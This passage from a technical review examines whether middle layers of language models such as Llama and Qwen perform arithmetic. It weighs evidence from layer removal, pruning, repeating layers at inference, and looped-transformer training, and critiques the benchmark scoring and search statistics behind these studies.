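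The researchers tested four versions of each model: the pretrained one, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on solutions from a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The same layers were critical in all four versions, regardless of how difficult the problems were. The models therefore seem to acquire this structure while learning to predict text, and later training leaves it in place.

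Nepal and colleagues also blanked attention and the MLP separately in the instruction-tuned models. In Llama's layer 15, both contributed to the drop. In layer 18, removing attention had little effect, while removing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. These results fit the patching experiments well. In those experiments, the numbers reached the last position from layer 15, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* places the formation of the sum in the same model's layer 18 MLP, assuming both studies number the layers alike. The match is incomplete, because layer 16 also brings numbers to the last position but is not one of the critical layers.

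One sample problem asks how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen set up the right division but wrote 120/0.4 = 2400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama wrote 20/8 = 4 instead of 2.5, and later 480/60 = 96 instead of 8. Both models still wrote fluently and chose sensible steps, but one problem is not enough to show that most errors are arithmetic mistakes like these.

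In a more exploratory test, the researchers clustered the vectors of all tokens in a long prompt and compared the clusters at each layer with those at the first. The clusters changed most in layers 13 to 18 of Llama and 20 to 25 of Qwen for mathematics prompts, and these ranges include the critical layers. They changed little for TriviaQA prompts. The test used only one prompt per task, and the researchers note that the trivia prompt contained fewer kinds of token.

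### Long solutions magnify small losses

The contrast with factual recall is partly due to length, because a word problem needs a series of correct steps while a trivia question needs only one short answer. Suppose blanking a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 85%. The chance of getting all the steps right in an eight-step solution then falls from 92% to 27%, even though the layer might matter no more to a calculation than to a fact.

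GSM8K scores also fall sharply under many other kinds of damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes two models that combine attention with another way of moving information between tokens. Removing whole groups of components reduced their GSM8K scores to 0% in nearly every case, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual judgement, mostly fell by less than 6%. A steep fall on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that the removed part did arithmetic.

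### Testing arithmetic by itself

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much simpler test of pruned models, which have had layers permanently removed to make them smaller and faster. The researchers gave the models 200 problems with three single-digit numbers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked whether the right digit had the highest score as the first token of the answer. The models could not write out steps, so errors could not build up over a long solution.

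Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially reduced its accuracy. The researchers report that Qwen-2.5-7B often made calculation mistakes in its written solutions after they removed deeper layers. This agrees with Nepal and colleagues' finding that some layers are critical, although the two teams share several members and used the same model families.

Shrestha and colleagues then removed a quarter of the layers from models of three families. Average accuracy on the arithmetic test fell from 72.5% to 29%. Retraining the pruned models on answers written by the originals raised it only to 51.1%. For Qwen, the researchers also let the model write a free-form answer:

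| Qwen-2.5-7B | First token of the answer | Free-form answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After retraining | 74% | 59% |

Pruning lowered the scores in both columns by almost the same number of points, so the damage was already present in the first token. The researchers pruned the seven layers that changed their input vectors least, which is a common test for redundancy. A layer can therefore look redundant by this measure and still matter for arithmetic.

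More training doesn't necessarily repair the loss. A public version of Llama-3.1-8B had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. It scored 13% on the arithmetic test, compared with 58% for the complete model and about 10% for guessing among ten digits. Its developers chose the layers differently and removed twice as many, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

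Tests that remove many layers show that depth matters, but not where the calculation takes place. Shrestha and colleagues call their single-layer tests "diagnostic rather than predictive", because the effect of removing several layers may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Wrong reasoning and wrong arithmetic

The researchers examined 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the complete Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and retrained one to see how much arithmetic contributes to failures on word problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sorted the answers by cause. Answers with a calculation error but no reasoning error rose from 14 in the complete model to 23 in the pruned one, while those with only reasoning errors stayed about the same, at 67 and 66.

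These figures make arithmetic look like the main casualty, but they leave out how many more problems the pruned model got wrong. The complete model failed on 10.6% of the problems and the pruned one on 70.6%. Scaling the samples to these totals gives a different picture:

| Cause of failure, per 100 problems | Complete | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 7.1 | 46.6 |
| Calculation only | 1.5 | 16.2 |
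| Both | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Format or extraction of the answer | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Calculation errors grew faster, but about two-thirds of the additional failures came from reasoning alone. A drop in GSM8K score therefore does not measure how much a model's arithmetic has declined, even when its arithmetic has clearly become worse.

### When the model only has to choose

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang et al., 2025) found much smaller effects in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one layer at a time lowered scores on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, by at most 6 points on one measure and 8 on another. The drops began in the early layers and continued into the middle ones, without a sharp peak. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, removing early layers lowered the score by up to 30 points, while removing later ones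 made almost no difference.

The scoring method probably explains much of the contrast with GSM8K. On MathQA, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the available options and counted the problem as correct if the right option scored highest, so the model didn't have to write an answer. If the options for 347 + 231 were 578, 341 and 903, a model that could only estimate the sum would still choose correctly. If it had to write the answer, an error in any digit would make it wrong.

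Song and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects layer-removal results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B seemed to matter. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops in performance. The small drops across many layers on MathQA are therefore poor evidence that arithmetic is spread evenly across the network.

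When the model generated its answers, some of the sensitive layers were also outside the middle. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply when the researchers removed layer 6, 23 or 35 (the final layer). Disabling any one of certain attention heads in layer 35 lowered accuracy by about 60 points. The model does almost no further calculation after these heads, so the loss may come from damage to the output rather than to the arithmetic.

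### Needed, but for what?

Removing a layer also gives the later layers unfamiliar input, a problem Ferrando and colleagues warn about for ablation in general. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing layer 18 may disrupt layer 19 even if layer 18 did no arithmetic. This could harm arithmetic more than factual recall, because a small disturbance can change a digit without changing which city the model names.

Retraining the remaining layers recovered about half of the average loss on the arithmetic test. This may be because the layers adapted to the unfamiliar vectors they now received as input, or because they learned to do the missing calculation themselves.

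Narrower cuts reduce this problem. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked only the last position's attention in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B and still saw sharp drops, so the layer's importance is not just a side effect of removing it whole. But the model would fail just as badly without a layer that delivers the numbers as without the MLPs that add them. Removal therefore shows that a model needs a layer, but other methods, such as patching, are needed to find out what the layer does.

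In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) made another narrow intervention. While Llama-3.1-8B worked on an arithmetic problem, they replaced the vector at one token with an uninformative average, layer by layer. Every number mattered until about the middle of the network, and hardly at all after that. Numbers needed for later steps did not matter for longer than the others, so the researchers concluded that the model does not work through the steps in successive layers. The test does not establish this, because it shows only when the model no longer needs the numbers at their original positions. The model could still work through the steps in successive layers at the last position.

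The strong version of the claim also requires that the critical layers matter little for other tasks. The results for factual recall support this, as do those for summarization, which stayed largely stable when Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers. The results for computer code do not support it, because Qwen made many more mistakes in matching parentheses without layer 23, the same layer whose removal ruins its mathematics. The layer may contain separate neurons for arithmetic and for parentheses, or one mechanism that serves both, and removing the whole layer cannot show which.

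## What happens when middle layers are run twice

Instead of removing layers, a researcher can run them twice. If the middle layers do the calculating, a second run through them might improve the answer. This needs no further training. Each layer's input and output are vectors of the same length, so the output of layer 51 can go back into layer 45.

### A scan over all blocks

In *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026), David Noel Ng describes doing this with Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model, on two gaming graphics cards. For each start layer i and end point j, the model runs up to layer j − 1, jumps back to layer i and continues to the end. With i = 45 and j = 52, it runs the layers in this order:

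0, 1, …, 50, 51, 45, 46, …, 78, 79

Layers 45 to 51 run twice, so the model has 87 layers instead of 80. An 80-layer model contains 3,240 possible blocks (80 × 81 / 2), so the test for each block had to be short. Ng used 16 mathematics questions and 16 questions from EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges people's emotions. The mathematics questions included cube roots and multiplications of 14-digit numbers, and the model had to answer immediately.

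Models rarely get such answers exactly right, so Ng gave partial credit. If one number is shorter, the rule first fills it up with zeros on the right. For the correct answer a and the guess g, the score is then:

score = (1 − |a − g| / larger of a and g) × (1 − missing digits / length of the longer number)

Suppose the answer is 4302459 and the model writes 430245, leaving out the last digit. Appending a zero to the guess gives 4302450, which is off by 9, so the first factor is almost 1. One of the seven digits is missing, so the second factor is 1 − 1/7, and the score is 0.857.

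The best block for both tests combined was layers 45 to 51, at a relative depth of 0.56 to 0.64. Ng submitted the enlarged model to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with six benchmarks, and it came first. In relative terms, its score rose by 8.16% on MATH, a set of competition problems (from about 36 to 39 out of 100), and by 17.72% on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Its score fell by 2.05% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. Ng nevertheless wrote in a short announcement, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), that all the benchmarks had improved.

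The leaderboard result is the best evidence in the first post, because Ng had not used those benchmarks to choose the block. But models write out their working on MATH, so the gain could come from better planning as well as better arithmetic.

### The argument for indivisible units

Ng's main argument, also in the announcement, is that training creates separate circuits in the stack of layers, which work only as a whole. Repeating one layer would then be like repeating one step of a seven-step recipe. Ng bases this on the finding that only repeating blocks of about seven layers helped. Repeating a single layer or too few layers did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse.

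This is close to the strong version of the claim about middle layers, with the addition that the unit has sharp boundaries. If it is right, running a single layer twice should not help in other models either, which we can check against Ng's second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026).

The second post covers Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. The unmodified model scored 0.876 on the 16 mathematics questions. Repeating layers 24 to 34 raised this score by 0.120, while running layer 10 alone three times raised it by 0.077 with two extra layer runs instead of 11. Layer 10 has a relative depth of 0.16, so it lies before the middle layers. Another configuration repeated three separate layers, around 19, 43 and 51, and raised the score by 0.033.

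Ng then tested 397 of the best configurations on more questions: 60 square roots, 30 multiplications, 30 cube roots and 139 EQ-Bench scenarios. Four configurations offered the best combined gain for their size, meaning that no other was both smaller and better:

| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Gain in mathematics | Gain in EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
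| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Ng thinks the table confirms the idea of circuits, with a core unit around layers 30 to 34. However, repeating layer 33 alone gives 87% of the largest combined gain, which is hard to reconcile with a unit that works only as a whole. Ng counts this layer as a block of length one and jokingly admits that this makes for a nicer story.

The gains in mathematics are also very small. An average gain of 0.028 on 120 questions is equivalent to full marks on about three more questions, and 0.018 to about two. The gains in judging emotions are three to five times as large, whereas one would expect mathematics to gain more if layers 30 to 34 were a calculating unit.

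### A score that rewards rough size

The scoring rule makes it hard to tell whether a model calculates better at all. Here are some other guesses for 4302459:

| Guess | Correct leading digits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4302458 | 6 | 1.000 |
| 4300000 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 4000000 | 1 | 0.930 |
| 5000000 | 0 | 0.860 |
| 430245 | 6 | 0.857 |

The scoring rule mainly rewards answers with the right length and one or two correct leading digits, so a rough estimate can score well. A model that writes 5,000,000 scores slightly higher than one that gets the first six digits right but omits the seventh. Repeating a block could therefore raise the score by making the model less likely to drop a digit, without improving its multiplication.

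Small transformers learn the first digits of a product much more easily than the middle ones, so exact-match scores on the middle digits would be a much better test of a calculating unit. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* reports no exact-match results.

### Choosing the best of thousands

With 16 questions, raising the score of one answer from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.0625. The best block's gain of 0.120 in Qwen3.5-27B is therefore equivalent to about two answers improving by that much. Ng had measured 4,643 configurations of this model in all.

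A search this large would find apparent gains even if repetition did not help. Suppose repeating a block had no effect on average, but randomly shifted the model's score with a standard deviation of 0.03. We would then expect the best of 1,000 independent blocks to score about 0.10 above the unmodified model. Real blocks are not independent, since repeating layers 24 to 34 is almost the same as repeating layers 24 to 33, so the true figure would be lower. But this overlap also means that neighbouring blocks can all do well on the same questions by chance, so smooth areas of improvement in Ng's charts are weaker evidence than they look.

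Repeating layers 24 to 34 had added 0.210 to the two scores combined. In the second test, on the larger sets, it added at most 0.129, because a larger gain would have put it among the four best configurations. Those four have the same problem to a lesser degree, because Ng chose them from the 397 by their results on the same questions used to score them.

*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such a search directly. Two blocks looked better than the standard choice on an average of 16 benchmarks. One raised the average of Qwen3-0.6B by 1.33 percentage points, and the other raised that of Qwen3-1.7B by 0.92. But on about 14,000 MMLU exam questions, given with worked examples, the same blocks lowered accuracy by 1.21 and 1.38 points.

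An informal replication of Ng's method is based on even less data. *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* reports that repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised its GSM8K score from 48% to 64%, or from 24 to 32 correct answers out of 50. The rise on logical deduction, from 11 correct answers to 38, is too large to be ordinary chance, but something other than better reasoning could have caused it, such as a change in how the model presents its answers.

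### Full steps and smaller steps

Chen and colleagues tested repetition more systematically, in seven model families, and found that plain repetition usually makes a model worse. In a small Qwen3 model, four passes through four middle layers lowered average accuracy by 10.2 points. In Qwen3-1.7B, six passes lowered it from 55.6% to 37.9%.

Their explanation starts from the residual stream. A block of layers adds a change F(x) to its input x, so its output is x + F(x). The later layers have learned to work with vectors that have moved by one such change. After a second full pass, the vector has moved further than they expect. The remedy is to take several smaller steps that together cover about the same distance:

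new x = x + F(x) / K

Here K is the number of passes. Suppose a block moves a value 60% of the way towards 20. Starting from 10, the unmodified model reaches 16, and a second full pass takes the value to 18.4. Two half steps each cover 30% of the remaining distance, so the value moves to 13 and then to 15.1, which is close to the 16 that the later layers usually receive. The main method also mixes this result with the output of an ordinary single pass, which brings it even closer to 16.

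With smaller steps, repetition no longer ruins the model, and it sometimes helps a little. Of 45 model-benchmark combinations, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by less than that, and 6 got worse. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Most of the benchmarks that improved are multiple-choice tests relying heavily on knowledge. The study contains no test of direct arithmetic.

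With layers 17 to 19 repeated, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 5.6 points in high-school mathematics and 5.9 in college physics on MMLU, while its average over all 57 subjects fell by 0.1. These gains are some evidence that the repetition helps with mathematics, but each of these two subjects has at most a few hundred questions, and a few of the 57 subjects will show large gains by chance. The questions are also multiple-choice, so the model never has to produce every digit of an answer.

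Chen and colleagues' detailed list gives the best configuration found in each case, with different layers and numbers of passes, although they present the method as one fixed recipe without tuning for each benchmark. Their test on Qwen3-30B-A3B was cleaner because they fixed the layers in advance. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on eight benchmarks but fell by 1.5 points on the hardest part of another. They ran 19 tasks but tabulated only those where at least one of two methods helped.

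Their evidence against plain repetition is also weakest for two passes, the case closest to Ng's. One chart shows accuracy falling with every added pass, but a table shows a 0.51-point gain from two plain passes through four layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The severe losses come from four or more passes, or from repeating larger blocks of layers. Running all 28 layers twice, even with smaller steps, lowered accuracy by 27.7 points.

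### Averaging the passes

In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried every block in Gemma 2 2B, using three plain passes. Repeating any block lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. This is a stronger negative result than a few failed examples, because a search over all blocks would normally find at least some that improved accuracy by chance.

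The researchers then averaged the vectors from the different passes, including the ordinary run. With this averaging, repeating some blocks helped, and the best block in Gemma 2 2B was layers 10 to 13. They kept the chosen block for all other benchmarks, so the results on those benchmarks did not influence the choice.

| GSM8K | Unmodified | Repeated and averaged | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
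| Gemma 2 2B | 25.0% | 26.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.3% |

The smaller model's one-point gain is within the stated margin of error of about 1.2 points. In Llama-3-8B, running the middle layers twice raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others.

The last column comes from a control in which Lys and colleagues replaced the change that repetition makes to the vectors with random noise of the same size. Noise did worse than averaged repetition on most tests with the Gemma models, so the direction of the change seems to matter. The comparison slightly favours repetition, because the researchers had searched for the block where repetition worked best but had not done the same for noise.

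### Choosing layers for each question

If different problems need different amounts of calculation, no single block will suit them all. *Programs-of-Layers*, a method from an earlier study, lets a model skip or repeat blocks differently for every question. A blog post by Ng prompted Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues to look into repetition, and they reproduced and extended the earlier study in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026).

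The researchers first tested every block of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B on part of MMLU-Pro. Repeating layers 18 to 22 gave the best result, an improvement over the unmodified model. Repeating or skipping blocks that crossed layer 6 ruined the model. Skipping layers from about layer 25 on did little harm.

For mathematics, they used 2,000 problems at each of five levels of difficulty and limited each answer to 50 tokens. A search tried many ways of skipping and repeating layers for each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B solved:

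| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 48.2 | 46.0 | 35.6 | 28.2 | 9.4 |
| One fixed change for all problems | 48.2 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 10.1 |
| Best change for each problem | 88.5 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 46.7 |

The high scores in the last row come from a search that used the right answers. It counted a problem as solved if any of the many versions of the model got it right. The middle row is the fair test, because Westerhoff and colleagues chose one change for each level using separate problems. On average, these changes did not help.

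A network trained to choose the right change for each problem did not improve calculation either. In the researchers' own set-up, its first choice was always the ordinary layer order. In the original set-up, it produced gains only by repairing the format of the answers, and one fixed change for all problems did this better. In Qwen3-32B, a fixed change raised accuracy at the second level from 51.6% to 62.0% because the model answered sooner, not because it calculated better. Without the change, its answers had often run into the 50-token limit.

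Wrong answers close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be correctable by these changes as unrelated wrong answers. When a correction needed changes to two or more blocks, undoing one change made the answer wrong again in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the changes mostly help the model reach an answer it was already close to, and do not add new reasoning.

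On multiple-choice questions, many successful changes had even less to do with the content. They made Qwen3-8B more likely to pick a particular letter, which happened to be the right one. When the researchers shuffled the options, the changed versions did worse than the unmodified model.

### Early layers that also help

Running an early layer twice can also help. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) duplicated single attention layers in four Pythia models with 70 million to one billion weights, and tested them on ten language and reasoning tasks, none of them numerical arithmetic. Adding one copy of a layer from the first tenth of the network raised scores by an average of 8.8%. Duplicating middle layers had mixed effects, and duplicating late layers mostly made the models worse.

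These gains are relative, and the starting scores were low. On an odd-word-out task, duplicating the first layer of one model raised its score from 0.25 to 0.34, a difference of about eight of the 86 questions. This still conflicts with Ng's view that the first layers only translate the input and cannot usefully run again. In a limited test on Llama-3.1-8B, Eyal and colleagues also found an average gain of 6.8% from duplicating the first layer.

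| Study | Model | Layers that helped | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Qwen2-72B | 45–51 of 80 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Ng | Qwen3.5-27B | 26–33 of 64 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 18–22 of 36 | 0.50–0.61 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15–18 of 36 | 0.42–0.50 |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 10–13 of 26 | 0.38–0.50 |
| Replication of Ng's method | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7–9 of 64 | 0.11–0.14 |
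| Eyal and colleagues | Pythia, four sizes | First tenth | 0–0.10 |

Most of the repeated blocks lie between 0.4 and 0.65 of the way through their models, a range that includes the depth at which Llama-3-8B adds numbers. But in these studies, repeating layers at that depth helped with pronouns, emotions and exam questions, so the match is weak evidence about arithmetic in particular.

Results also conflict on which model sizes benefit from repetition. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that it improved models with fewer than three billion weights by 0.4% to 10.0% on 250 questions but worsened models with seven billion or more. Ng found gains in models with 27 billion and 72 billion weights.

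### Rival explanations

Ng explains the effect as a second pass through a calculating unit. Extra layers could in theory help with a long multiplication, since they add steps that can use the results of earlier ones. But running a unit again after it has finished its calculation does not necessarily improve the result. In GPT-J, certain MLPs read two numbers and write their sum. The residual stream still contains the two numbers afterwards, so a second pass might write the same sum again and strengthen it, or it might just as well treat the sum as a new input and corrupt it. Repeating the block would help with carries only if it could continue a partly finished chain of carries.

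Chen and colleagues instead propose that the layers follow a smooth path, which smaller steps trace more accurately. Their own experiments count against a literal version of this. If the path were smooth, more refined methods of following it should work better than simple half steps, but the three they tried lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 to 0.9 points. They acknowledge that the repeated block does not behave like a smooth path in practice.

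The remaining possibility is that middle layers merely tolerate being repeated, as they tolerate being removed or reordered. Each layer makes a modest change to a vector whose format stays much the same, so running some layers again does limited damage. Repetition would then change a few answers, some for the better, and a search would pick the blocks that happen to fix more answers than they spoil on the test questions. This explanation fits the near misses that Westerhoff and colleagues could correct, the gains that vanished on new questions, and the apparent benefit of repeating very different blocks.

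Ng's evidence that the middle layers share a format fits the idea that the model merely tolerates repeated layers at least as well as the idea that those layers form units that calculate. Ng gave Qwen3.5-27B a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. From roughly layer 10 to layer 50, sentences with the same content had more similar vectors than sentences in the same language. If layers 30 and 34 work in the same format, each can take the other's output as input. That would explain why the loop does no harm, but not why it should improve a multiplication. The clear separation in Ng's chart also comes partly from the method, because subtracting the average of only four vectors forces some pairs to look opposed whenever others look alike.

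Tolerance and selection do not fully explain the results. Ng's leaderboard gains came from benchmarks not used in the search, and random noise did not match averaged repetition in the Gemma models. A reader of the replication suggested that repetition might help by disrupting something added in later training that held the model back. Repaired answer formats are an example of such a gain, because a model that more often writes a bare, complete number will score higher on Ng's questions even if it calculates no better.

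### An experiment to separate them

In a decisive test, researchers would choose which block to repeat before looking at any scores. Layers 15 to 18 of Llama-3-8B are a candidate. Patching shows that the numbers reach the last position in layers 15 and 16, and in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, their sum forms in layer 18. Researchers could compare repeating these layers with repeating other blocks of four layers, taking smaller steps, and adding noise of the same size.

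The problems should be thousands of new sums of six-digit numbers, which Llama 3 reads as two tokens each, with exact scoring. Some should have no carry between the tokens, some a carry that starts in the nearest column, and some a carry that passes through several nines. Two further tasks would serve as controls: copying a six-digit number, to detect changes in format, and recalling a fact. The explanations then make different predictions:

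| | Second pass through a unit | Finer steps | Tolerance and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block chosen by patching | Beats other blocks | Similar to other middle blocks | No reliable gain |
| Sums that improve most | Those with long carry chains | No particular kind | Near misses, different for each block |
| Copying and facts | Little change | Small gains as well | Gains and losses at random |
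| Full or smaller steps | Full steps can help | Smaller steps needed | Smaller steps do less damage |

Patching the vector between the two passes would test the first explanation more directly. After the first pass, the researcher would replace only the part of the vector that represents the carry with the same part from another sum, leaving the digits unchanged. If the second pass continues the calculation, the answer should change by exactly that carry. If it starts again from the digits, it should restore the original carry and leave the answer as it was. Later layers could also change the answer by using the swapped carry directly, so the researcher would need to apply the same patch to a model that runs the block only once, for comparison.

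## Models trained to reuse their middle layers

Repeating layers in an already trained model gives the later layers unfamiliar input, which may hide a benefit of the extra steps. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the model with the layers already repeated. The repeated layers then learn to work on their own output, and the later layers learn to use the result.

### Reading, repeating and writing

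Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers read the text, a block of four layers runs r times, and two more layers write the output:

e = reading layers(text)

s₀ = random vectors

sᵢ = middle block(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

output = writing layers(sᵣ)

With 32 passes, the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers but stores the weights of only eight. The block receives e on every pass, so the digits of a sum would stay available throughout. The number of passes varied randomly during training, with an average of 32, so the trained model can run with more or fewer.

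Extra passes kept improving results for longer on GSM8K than on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On prompts that required numerical reasoning, some of the model's vectors also moved in orbits from one pass to the next. These orbits resemble the circles on which GPT-J places numbers, but they trace changes in a vector over many passes rather than the positions of different numbers, and they do not show that the model adds by rotation.

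Geiping and colleagues chose to loop the middle layers for their tolerance of repetition. Earlier studies of ordinary models had found these layers interchangeable and the first and last layers clearly different. In the trained model, the looped block must do most of the computation, since it accounts for 128 of the 132 layers run. This follows from the design and is not evidence of where an ordinary model such as Llama-3-8B calculates.

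### Repeated layers and distinct layers

A looped model runs more layers than it stores, so a fair test must compare it with two ordinary models, one with the same number of weights and one that does the same amount of computation.

In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons with small models of about 200 million weights and 12 layers. Each layer could repeat up to three times and learned how much each pass should contribute. The researchers measured performance on mathematics in bits per byte, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the reference text.

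| Model | Layers run | Mathematics (bits per byte) | Common-sense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, same number of weights | 12 | 2.163 | 47.7% |
| 12 layers with loops | Up to 36 | 1.687 | 50.1% |
| 36 distinct layers | 36 | 1.801 | 52.3% |

Looping lowered the mathematics score by 22% compared with the 12-layer model and by about 6% compared with the 36-layer one. The 36-layer model did best on common sense, probably because its extra weights can store more facts. Allowing seven passes instead of three improved the mathematics score only slightly, to 1.659.

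Reusing the same weights would suit a calculation that applies one rule many times, as column addition does. But bits per byte measures how well a model predicts all the text in a solution, so the score can improve without the model getting more answers right. The largest gains were in precalculus and intermediate algebra, where much of the difficulty isn't arithmetic.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, measured accuracy instead. They compared a 24-layer model design with 1.7 billion weights to versions with only 12 distinct layers. The "reasoning primitives" in the table are short tasks such as copying words or tracing a value through the assignments a = 3, c = a.

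| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 24 | 24 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Half the layers | 12 | 12 | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| All 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| Middle four layers run four times | 12 | 24 | 6.9% | 39.9% |

On word problems, the task closest to arithmetic, the model with a looped middle block scored slightly higher than the 12-layer model but only about half as high as the full model. Repeated layers were therefore a poor substitute for distinct ones on this task. Looping helped more with copying and tracing values, which take several steps but little or no calculation.

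Kapl and colleagues also tested models that grow during training. These start with a few layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicate the middle ones. The copies can then develop separately. The better of two such methods used roughly 80% as much training compute as the full model in the table and produced an ordinary 24-layer model that got 18.2% of the word problems right, compared with the full model's 13.6%.

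Repeating a middle block in the grown models raised their accuracy at copying words, by up to a factor of two, even though they had not been trained on loops. The normally trained model rarely improved. Whether a second pass helps therefore depends on how the model got its layers, which may be one reason the experiments on finished models disagree.

### Which layers to loop

In a further experiment, Kapl and colleagues trained the 24-layer models to repeat one block of four layers once during the last part of their training, which contained more mathematics than before. They tried all six blocks. Layers 8 to 11, at a relative depth of 0.33 to 0.46, were the best choice overall:

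| GSM8K accuracy | Normally trained model | Grown model |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| Layers 8–11 repeated | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Layers 12–15 repeated | 11.8% | 15.5% |

In the normally trained model, the best loop added two percentage points, or about 26 of the 1,319 test questions. The extra mathematics in the training text had added eight points before any looping. Looping layers 8 to 11 beat looping layers 12 to 15 by just 11 questions in that model, though the grown model shows the same order. Llama-3.1-8B forms its sums at about the same relative depth as layers 12 to 15, so those layers might have been expected to do better if the gain came from repeating an addition unit, but the normally trained model may well add at a different depth from Llama.

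Other studies point to different layers. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried a loop at different positions in a 12-layer model that fills in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Looping near layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, predicted text best, although every position they tried was better than no loop. In the models of Frey and colleagues, where each layer learned separately how to use the loop, the later layers used the most passes and the early ones the fewest.

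*ARLoop* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.2 billion weights that runs its whole stack of layers three times, rather than repeating only a middle block. Each layer can draw selectively on earlier results. The model beat the much larger one of Geiping and colleagues on all the tasks in the comparison, including mathematics. This shows that a looped model can do well in mathematics without layers reserved for reading and writing. It doesn't show that looping the whole stack is better, because the two models also differ in training data and in many details of design.

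### Converting a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of computation. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) instead converted three trained models of about one billion weights each. From the 22 layers of TinyLlama, they kept layers 0 to 3 for reading, 10 to 17 for the loop and 18 to 21 for writing. They removed the other six and trained the converted model further, using an average of four passes through the loop. They also trained the unconverted model on the same additional text.

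| Version of TinyLlama | Layers run | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | 22 | 46.2% | 14.4% |
| Converted, one pass | 16 | 25.6% | 8.8% |
| Converted, 32 passes | 264 | 52.0% | 14.5% |

The converted model, with about 73% of the original weights in its layers, gained almost six points on GSM8K but almost nothing on the harder MATH benchmark. Looping takes more computation per training token. But when McLeish and colleagues compared models given equal training computation, in separate runs on mathematical text, the converted ones still scored higher on both benchmarks.

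The model was trained to use several passes, so stopping after one damages it, much as removing layers would. The low score with one pass is therefore not evidence that the loop contains the arithmetic.

In one of the runs on mathematical text, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.6% with one pass to 32.4% with two and 38.0% with four, then levelled off, reaching 37.9% with 32. If each pass carried a calculation one step further, extra passes should let the model solve problems that need more steps. The lack of improvement after four passes doesn't support this idea, but the calculations in GSM8K are mostly short and may not need more than four. McLeish and colleagues say that using more passes than in training to solve harder problems is still an unsolved problem.

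They chose which layers to keep by comparing how well different selections learned to predict ordinary web text. The looped layers span relative depths of 0.45 to 0.77, which includes the depth at which Llama-3-8B adds, but the choice was not based on arithmetic.

### Word problems and plain sums

Most of these gains are on word problems, where better planning may matter more than better arithmetic. The models also write out their steps, so they can run the loop again for every token.

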